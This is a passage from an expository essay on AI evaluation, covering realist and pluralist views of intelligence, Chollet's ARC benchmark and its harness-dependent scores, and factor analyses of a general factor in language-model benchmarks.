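A realist can reply to the charge of "no operational gains" that the person paying for an evaluation often wants to know about one untested task, such as summarising contracts, rather than the average over *Q*. Any prediction about contracts has to assume that they have something in common with the tested tasks. Dhar and colleagues make a similar assumption when they promise guarantees about "unseen but related tasks", which require knowing what makes tasks related.

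*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats this as a matter of *projectibility*, an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but we expect only "green" to hold for the next emerald.

Test scores have the same weakness. System A's results fit both "good at office work" and "good at tasks that were on the internet before its training ended". The two descriptions lead to different predictions about a new kind of contract, and evaluators cannot tell from the average score which description is right. A hypothesis about how A gets its answers might let them decide, and they can test it with newly written tasks or by looking inside the system.

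*Just aware enough* (2026), on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, takes a similar position. It draws on Hernández-Orallo, who recommends testing specialised systems task by task and general ones for their abilities. On this account, any judgment that covers unfamiliar conditions or cases where things go wrong requires information about abilities. The paper also cites Harding and Sharadin (2024), who define a model as having a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Because the definition uses the word "would", a claim that a model has a capability also covers attempts that nobody has observed.

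This is a strong reply, but it doesn't prove that there is one general intelligence, or even that the shared thing is a cause. An evaluator could note that earlier systems with high scores in algebra and programming were usually good at contracts, and predict the same of A. That works as long as new systems resemble old ones, but the evaluator would have little warning when they no longer do. A realist theory could provide that warning if it were restricted and could turn out to be wrong. The unrestricted formula can't be used to predict performance on contracts, because *g*<sub>*t*</sub> for contracts could be anything.

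The Copenhagen position holds up best for someone who knows the population of tasks and cares only about average performance. A company that passes a known mix of customer requests to a model is roughly in this situation. It can test the model on many randomly drawn requests and report how success changes with difficulty, without referring to intelligence. Only a second random sample with a very different average would count against its estimate.

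### The companion paper: realists and pluralists

The same three researchers published their other paper, on realism and pluralism, in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Oldenburg and colleagues aim to show that researchers who look at the same results often disagree because they hold different, usually unspoken, ideas of what intelligence is. They do not argue for either realism or pluralism.

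Realism in this paper combines three claims: that a single universal computational process constitutes intelligence, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three. Most people fall somewhere between, so the paper includes a rubric for placing them. Six of its eight rows, reworded, are:

| | Realist signs | Mixed signs | Pluralist signs |
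|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of intelligence | One capacity | Many forms, perhaps with common principles | Many capacities with no common measure |
| Benchmarks | One score across domains | Scores for each domain, plus an overall ranking | Separate tests and no total |
| Comparisons | "X is more intelligent than Y" | "X is more intelligent at this task" | Ranking different systems is a mistake |
| Larger models do better | A step towards general intelligence | Progress with gaps | Better results on particular benchmarks |
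| Failures | More data, scale or engineering will fix them | Some are fixable, some fundamental | The system is the wrong kind for the task |
| Risk | General AI | Both general AI and present harms | Present harms in particular settings |

The other two rows concern the kind of model that researchers prefer to build and what they count as success.

A person can give realist answers in some rows and pluralist answers in others. Someone might believe in one universal process but test each domain separately because no universal test is practical yet. Someone else might believe in many incomparable forms of intelligence but study each one by breaking it down into simple algorithms. Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer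 distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist would do better to ask how dangerous, efficient or innovative a system is relative to particular others.

A pluralist should therefore refuse to add up benchmark scores from different domains. Oldenburg and colleagues give examples of tests that cover one subject, such as FANToM, which tests whether a model can keep track of what different people know, and EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world. But *E*<sub>G</sub>, the measure that the three researchers recommended in November 2025, adds up scores from every task in *Q*, which the rubric treats as a sign of realism.

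This also explains why they classify Legg and Hutter in two ways. The companion paper treats the universal intelligence formula as realist because it gives every environment a weight, which assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another. The earlier paper cites the same definition for its emphasis on a wide range of goals. When the tasks can be listed, the two measures have the same form:

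Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) and *E*<sub>G</sub>(*M*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *Q*(*t*) *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*t*).

If weights make Υ realist, they make *E*<sub>G</sub> realist too. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, is likewise an example of generality in one paper and of realist benchmark design in the other. In the earlier paper, "realist" describes people who posit a property behind the total score, but in the companion it also covers people who merely think that a total makes sense, which is all that Legg and Hutter's formula requires.

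Some of the disagreements that Oldenburg and colleagues trace to these conceptions look more open to evidence than they suggest. One concerns *emergent abilities*, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In their account, realists see real leaps in ability, while pluralists suspect that pass-or-fail marking makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose a ten-step problem is marked correct only if every step is right. As a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from about 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35. An evaluator can check for this effect by marking the steps separately. More data would help less with another of their examples, whether a model that gives correct sums is doing arithmetic in the sense that a person does. Someone who holds the generality view can ignore that question as long as the sums are right.

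Oldenburg and colleagues connect realism with fear of superintelligence, because a system that keeps improving on a single general scale will eventually surpass people at everything. So realists look for methods of control that will work for any system. Pluralists prioritize harms in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation.

However, the connection is loose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single line, and they expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Someone who agrees with them could still worry about catastrophe, because a system that was superhuman at designing weapons would be dangerous even if it did badly at everything else.

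Realists and pluralists also differ over regulation. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to favour rules based on a system's general capabilities, such as licences for the most capable models, along with international safety standards, while pluralists tend to favour rules for each application and more democratic participation in setting them. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it classifies risks by how people use a system. The final Act combines both approaches, since it also imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when the computation used in training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which regulators can check without any theory of intelligence.

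## The ARC tests: an attempt to measure intelligence itself

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to stop trying to measure intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had argued in 2019 that most evaluators' benchmarks measured skill rather than intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet concluded that a test of intelligence has to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills that neither it nor its developers have prepared for.

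### Efficiency as a formula

In Chollet's framework, a system practises a task and produces a program that performs it. Skill belongs to the program, and intelligence belongs to the system that produced it. To measure intelligence he uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did, but he applies it to solutions and not to environments. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, *K*(*S*) its length in bits, and *K*(*S* | *X*) the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *X*. Chollet defines three quantities:

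- **Priors**, *P* = [*K*(*S*) − *K*(*S* | the system at the start)] / *K*(*S*). This is the share of the solution that the system already has before it practises.
- **Experience**, *E*, is the relevant new information that practice offers, added up step by step and divided by *K*(*S*). If a slow learner misses something and has to meet it again, it counts again.
- **Generalization difficulty**, *GD* = *K*(*S* | *S*<sub>train</sub>, the system at the start) / *K*(*S*), where *S*<sub>train</sub> is the shortest program that would have done best in practice. It is 0 if that program also works in the test, and higher if the test demands something different.

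The intelligence of a system over a set of tasks is then

*I* = average over tasks *T* of [ω<sub>*T*</sub> θ<sub>*T*</sub> Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*<sub>*C*</sub> × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)].

Here θ<sub>*T*</sub> is the required level of skill and ω<sub>*T*</sub> is the value someone places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of practice *C* that brings the system to that level, each weighted by its probability *p*<sub>*C*</sub>. By this measure, a system is intelligent to the extent that it needs little knowledge and practice to become skilled at valuable tasks that differ from what it practised.

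Suppose three systems reach the same skill at one task, each by a single course of practice (the numbers are invented):

| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Solution built in by its programmer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark of skill would give all three the same mark.

No method can calculate these lengths exactly, and they depend on the choice of reference machine, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The choice matters most when *S* is short, and the rules in Chollet's test can often be stated in one sentence.

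Chollet's formula is realist in aim. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", so he believes that something behind the scores produces them. Legg and Hutter's formula has to give equal scores to two agents that behave identically, but Chollet's can separate them if one started with more relevant knowledge. His formula doesn't describe the process itself, though, and a neural network and a program that searches through other programs could get the same score.

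In this respect the formula resembles a car's fuel economy, which anyone can calculate from the distance driven and the petrol used, without opening the bonnet. Fuel economy is a real property, and you can use it to predict how far the car will go on a full tank, but an engineer who wants to know why the car goes that far has to look at the engine.

Chollet also declines to make some claims that a realist might want. He does not present his definition as the "one true" definition, and he thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks. He compares it to physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate and yield a general factor, but a very fit person would still be helpless on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the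 longest. Chollet therefore gives weight only to tasks that matter to people.

### Coloured grids

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. In one puzzle, each example pairs a three-by-three input grid that has one grey cell in every row with an output grid in which each row is a single colour. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of that row in the output. The test-taker has to work out this rule from a few examples and then draw the output grid for a new input. An answer earns no marks unless every cell is correct.

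The original set had 1,000 tasks with an average of 3.3 examples each, and 200 of the tasks were secret. The tasks involve no language. Chollet tried to make them depend only on *core knowledge*, the assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects hold together and that small collections can be counted.

An ARC score was the share of tasks solved. It included the skill term of the formula but left out *GD* / (*P* + *E*). Chollet tried to control these quantities through the design of the test. Everyone gets the same examples, which limits *E*, and the tasks need only core knowledge, which is meant to make *P* similar for everyone. The secret tasks are new, so *GD* should be high, but Chollet admitted that he had not measured it. He had also not shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else.

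These controls are weak for language models, which are trained on a large part of the internet before they attempt their first puzzle. Developers can also generate practice tasks, although Chollet wanted to make this difficult. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes programs that other researchers wrote to generate new examples for ARC's 400 public training tasks.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, trained a small neural network on 1,600 new ARC-style tasks. It got 17.6 per cent of the test grids right with three examples per task and 77.4 per cent with 24. The higher score was better than that of any of the much larger language models they tested. The network's design was the same both times, so anyone who compared the two scores without accounting for *E* would have mistaken the effect of extra practice for greater intelligence.

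ARC Prize, the non-profit that now runs the tests, also publishes the cost per task. Its *Leaderboard* calls the relation between cost and score a key measure of efficiency. But cost mostly reflects computation, which Chollet's paper lists as a different kind of efficiency and leaves out of its formula. A system could learn from a single example at enormous expense. It is also unclear what to count as a person's cost. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers earned about $12.78 per game attempted before bonuses, while the energy their brains used would have cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

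### Three versions

For several years, AI systems did poorly on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2024 competition scored about 54 per cent. It relied on large amounts of altered training data and on further training during the test. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 was tested on a different set of tasks and scored 76 per cent at low effort and 88 per cent at high effort. People averaged 64 per cent on the somewhat easier public tasks.

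ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | o3 preview, high effort | 88% |
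| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Progress on the games was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

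ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's formula than the earlier versions because its score depends on how many actions a player needs. Each action gives the player some information about the game, so the number of actions is a rough measure of *E*. In 2019 Chollet had suggested something similar, letting test-takers ask for new examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. The ARC-AGI-3 score still does not account for prior knowledge.

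ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. People who gave up therefore don't affect the standard, and a typical individual scores well below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

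### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI wrote that article because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

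When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness also keeps the hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
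| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In these games, keeping a memory of earlier work mattered more than thinking harder about each move. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

By Chollet's definition, each figure measures the intelligence of Astra combined with a particular harness. His definition of an intelligent system includes a state and a rule for updating it after feedback. A language model's internal values stay fixed while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be in the text that the harness gives back to it. A harness that deletes the reasoning changes the updating rule. Astra in one harness and Astra in the other are therefore two systems, which can have different amounts of intelligence.

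There are reasons to care about both. The people in ARC Prize's tests kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter makes the comparison with them fairer. Its two features contain no information about the games and should add almost nothing to *P*. But the Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to manage with notes of its own choosing. Astra already takes good notes, in a compact shorthand it devised for tracking objects and planning moves. However, a clever person with severe amnesia might also do badly with only a notebook, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't reason.

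Further software can change the score even more. Strands Agents, which makes a kit for building AI agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 reached that score using the kit, compared with 30.2 per cent on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If it holds up, Opus 5 and Astra are almost level when each has a suitable harness, although Astra scores twice as high in the Standard one. The ranking would then depend a good deal on how well each model copes with a poor memory.

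OpenAI concluded in July that evaluators should use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result, labelled as such. It called Astra a step change but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games are closed and predictable in ways that the world is not. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, had also said, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He was referring to the number of actions Astra took, which in the Provider Adapter was below the human standard on 96 per cent of levels.

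Critics objected to how people used the numbers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. The article also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. The accusation is somewhat plausible for the launch as a whole, since OpenAI altered five published figures within hours. It is less plausible for ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI had publicly defended the two settings five weeks before Astra appeared.

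Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers have no access to the Provider Adapter, while TNW says any developer can use its features. Both may be right, because OpenAI's customers can switch the features on, but a rival would have to build an equivalent for its own model.

Someone who holds the generality view only needs to choose the harness that users will have. A realist's claim is about a property of some system, so the realist should say where that system ends before seeing which boundary gives the better score.

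### Intended rules and shortcuts

A correct grid does not show how the test-taker found it. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) made simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to three models and asked for the rule in words as well as the grid. They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

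In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits every example, but it relies on arbitrary colour labels and gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second-smallest of the least common numbers and happened to be right.

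| | Correct grids | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73.0% | 7% |

The difference between models and people is probably real but less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, people's share of such rules would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models saw tables of numbers, which lend themselves to rules about numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the tables.

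When the models saw pictures, the score instead understated how often they understood the puzzles. o3 drew only 29.2 per cent of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles. For Gemini the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent.

On the generality view, shortcuts matter only if the task distribution includes puzzles where they fail, such as the same puzzle with the colours renumbered. To a realist, a right answer reached by a shortcut is still poor evidence of the ability the puzzle was meant to test.

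The PotARCin study, also from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, tested whether a model that had solved a puzzle could use the rule in other ways. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program for the rule, identify which new examples followed it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Five recent models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but passed all five of the new tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 puzzles written for the study, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent.

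Much of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The study also has no human comparison group, and few people could write the program.

Beger and colleagues also argue that models contradict their own rules. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21 per cent of the time. But a low figure was nearly guaranteed, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. The figure still shows that most of these mistakes were failures to apply a rule that the model could state on another occasion.

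The change in ranking is harder to explain away. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer ordinary puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63.4 against 72.9 per cent) but passed all five tests almost twice as often (38.6 against 20.6 per cent). If we want to know which model can do more with a rule, the usual score ranks these two in the wrong order.

Mondorf and colleagues instead gave their models ten test grids for every puzzle. Their best language model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right. If it had either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely, it would have got all ten right on 63.5 per cent of the puzzles and none on the rest. If every grid had been a separate gamble at the same odds, it would have got all ten right on about 1 per cent and at least one right on practically all of them. In fact it got all ten right on 23 per cent and at least one on 93 per cent. So it often had part of a rule,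 or a rule that it applied unreliably. (The study used only models that anyone can download, which are weaker than Astra.)

Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the model. They compared its internal representation of one puzzle with its representations of two others, one that shared a feature with the first, such as moving objects, and one that did not. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the first puzzle's representation was closer to that of the puzzle with the shared feature 73.4 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Choosing puzzles that looked alike reduced this only to 71.6 per cent. The model therefore represents something that different puzzles have in common, which is the kind of evidence a realist should look for. But the researchers have not shown that the model uses these representations to produce its answers.

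### Why the test keeps changing

ARC Prize has twice released a new version as AI systems caught up with the old one, and it is already considering the next. This can be a sound way to refine a measure. Examination boards set a new French paper every year because pupils have seen the last one, and nobody concludes from this that ability in French isn't real. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, and ARC-AGI-3 corrects faults in the first test that he listed in the original paper, including all-or-nothing marking and a lack of interaction. So a realist can hold that each new version is a better measure of the same property.

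Unlike an examination board, which tries to keep its papers equally hard, ARC Prize concentrates each version of its tests on what AI systems cannot yet do. It says that the tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and general intelligence. Low initial scores therefore result from how the tasks were chosen. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's experiment suggests that a good part of this difference came from deleting the model's reasoning, rather than from ARC-AGI-3's games demanding much more of the same ability.

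A better check is Chollet's own prediction that a system able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to progress in other abilities. AI systems now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. If they can also learn other tasks as he predicted, the first version was a good test and its successors refine it. If they can't, the inference from ARC scores to general ability has failed once, and ARC Prize needs to explain why it should work for a later version.

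ARC Prize has recorded that one of its predictions failed. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, it expected AI systems to need more actions than people even in games they could solve, but Astra needed fewer. ARC Prize also prudently said in advance that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, but it left open what such a score would prove.

For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI to improve itself. Members of the public set the human standard for the games, but they could not do so for AI research. Chollet defines intelligence relative to a range of tasks, so by his definition such a test would measure intelligence over a different range. To find out whether it still had something in common with the old puzzles, ARC Prize would have to give both tests to the same systems and see whether results on one predict results on the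 other.

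## Do language models have a general factor?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark scores, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One paragraph of the write-up swaps these two figures.) So we can predict a model's rank on a maths benchmark almost as well from a coding benchmark as from another maths benchmark.

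This is the positive manifold that Spearman found in schoolchildren. In Krakauer's terms, a dominant first component would show that language models have psychometric *g*, but not that they have psychological *g*, a single capacity that produces the scores.

### What the analyses found

The earliest of these factor analyses found the least sign of a single factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. It settled on three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). The three-factor model fitted the scores poorly, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, but 29 language models are very few for a factor analysis.

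Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose study Kearns summarises, started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They tried to sort the tests into the broad abilities that psychologists find in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. A general factor that loaded on every test worked better. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning. Similarly, a pupil who has studied harder in every subject will get better marks in all of them, which produces a general factor, but may be no quicker than anyone else at learning something new.

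Most later studies also find one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one in scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found one in the company's July 2026 data. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one for six areas of creative work. This factor remained after a statistical control for fluid reasoning, so it probably reflects more than reasoning ability, but the control does not rule out effects of a model's size or age.

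Other studies find more than one dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a large general component and a much smaller one on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions are best for predicting missing scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) looks for separate skills and, by Zhu's account, finds eight.

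| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with abilities chosen in advance | A general factor with about 66% |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Epoch AI, components | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | Principal components | First component with about half, plus "Claudiness" |
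| Epoch AI, correlations | At least 5 per pair of tests | 17 | Rank correlations | Median 0.68 across categories, 0.79 within |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis, with and without model size | One dominant factor or two large ones, depending on how he treats the scores |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% |
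| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Predicting missing scores | Two dimensions, with over 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas | Factor analysis | One factor with 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Principal components and factor analysis | First component with 79.4% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Scores on five text benchmarks will usually correlate more strongly than scores on a collection that also includes video and computer use. Epoch AI filled in a model's missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks look more correlated than they are. The same model can appear several times in Zhu's 96 rows, with different settings for how long it reasons, so the rows represent fewer than 96 separate models.

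### One factor or several

The number of factors a study reports depends partly on its rule for how many to keep. A common rule, *parallel analysis*, compares the components of the real data with those of random data of the same shape and keeps only those larger than chance would produce. When there are few models, chance alone produces large components. In Krakauer's main analysis, a second component would have needed about 30 per cent of the variance to pass, but it could not have passed because the first had left only 10 per cent. Kearns used the same method and kept five factors, because with 4,395 models even a small component is larger than chance would produce.

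Prediction is a more useful test because it shows whether the extra factors help predict scores we have not seen. Zhu tried this on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. These benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the stopping rule. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven, using either one general factor or three factors.

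With linear methods, which predicted best, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Three factors also did better on the eight benchmarks that were not economic, so the advantage was not specific to paid work. The advantage is small, though, and a single factor predicted better with methods based on decision trees. Zhu hid only one benchmark at a time, so when that benchmark was economic, the other economic benchmarks could help predict it.

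A single overall score therefore works well for ranking models roughly, but less well for choosing one for a particular job, because models with the same score can have different strengths.

### How release dates create a general factor

Suppose five skills have nothing in common except that developers improve all of them every year. A model's score on each skill is the sum of a shared part, which depends only on when the model came out, and a part specific to that skill. Across models released over several years, the shared part has a variance of 9 and each specific part a variance of 1.

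1. Each score has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10.
2. Only the shared part makes two scores rise and fall together, so their correlation is 9/10 = 0.9.
3. When *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first principal component accounts for [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k* of the variance. Here that is (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 0.92.

Among models released on the same day, the shared part of the scores is constant, so the correlation between any two skills is zero. Knowing that one of these models was unusually good at algebra would give us no reason to expect it to be good at translation. Across the full set of models, however, the first component accounts for 92 per cent of the variance, which looks like very strong evidence for a general ability. The scores would also pass Spearman's tetrad test, because all the correlations are equal.

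This can badly affect real benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that its scores for METR's time horizon cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is much more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

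Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and found that release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of their variance. He then analysed how far each model was above or below the usual score for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and these differences still correlated at 0.71 on average between benchmarks.

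A rough calculation shows how much of the agreement comes from time. Suppose date explains 60 per cent of the variance in every benchmark, about the middle of his range. Date then contributes 0.6 to each correlation, and the other 40 per cent contributes 0.4 × 0.71, or 0.28, for a total of 0.88. By the formula above, that gives a first component of 91 per cent, almost exactly what he found. So improvement over time accounts for about two-thirds of the average correlation, but models of the same date still tend to be good or bad at everything together.

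Zhu's newer data show a similar pattern. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the tests' shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This fall of 14.9 points narrowly missed Zhu's prediction of at least 15.

Neither adjustment is perfect. A straight line misses any acceleration, and Krakauer reports that progress sped up around mid-2024. Models released after that would sit above the line on all the benchmarks, which would make the remaining scores correlate. But as Zhu notes, later models have better data and training methods, so subtracting the effect of date also removes some real progress.

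Models released on the same day can also differ in how much their developers spent on them. If a company releases a cheap model and an expensive one together, the expensive one may be better at all five skills because the company paid to improve each of them. Spending then replaces release date as the shared part in the example. Comparing models of the same age therefore cannot by itself show that their skills have a common source.

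### Did the general factor decline?

Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a change over time. He divided models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
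| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to developers all taking much the same approach at the time, building larger models and training them on more data, so scores rose together across benchmarks. Later, some developers specialised in models that reason at length before answering, and others in coding or tool use, so scores on different benchmarks became less correlated.

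Because there are so few models, he checked the results against chance by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real correlation. In all seven sets of models and benchmarks he tested, the first component was larger than chance would explain and the second was not. He did not test the last period because its four models and four benchmarks provide too little information, so he calls the apparent second factor in that period a descriptive observation.

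His own figures give further reason to doubt the value of 64 per cent. In the period with seven models, shuffled scores produced a first component that large about one time in twenty, and this would happen much more often with only four models. The last period's benchmarks could therefore have a good deal in common or nothing at all.

The fall between the second and third periods is better supported. When Krakauer added a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first component fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. He argues that time cannot explain this, because models within one period came out only months apart. But his second period lasted 13 months and his third only six. Models improve more over 13 months, and that alone would make the benchmarks agree more. The shuffling test compares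 each period with chance, so it cannot be used to determine whether 92 and 77 really differ.

*Saturation* is another possible cause. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink, and a few careless errors or badly written questions can decide the ranking. Correlations with other benchmarks then fall even if the models have not become more specialised. He discusses this problem himself and puts the ceiling for MMLU at 94 per cent.

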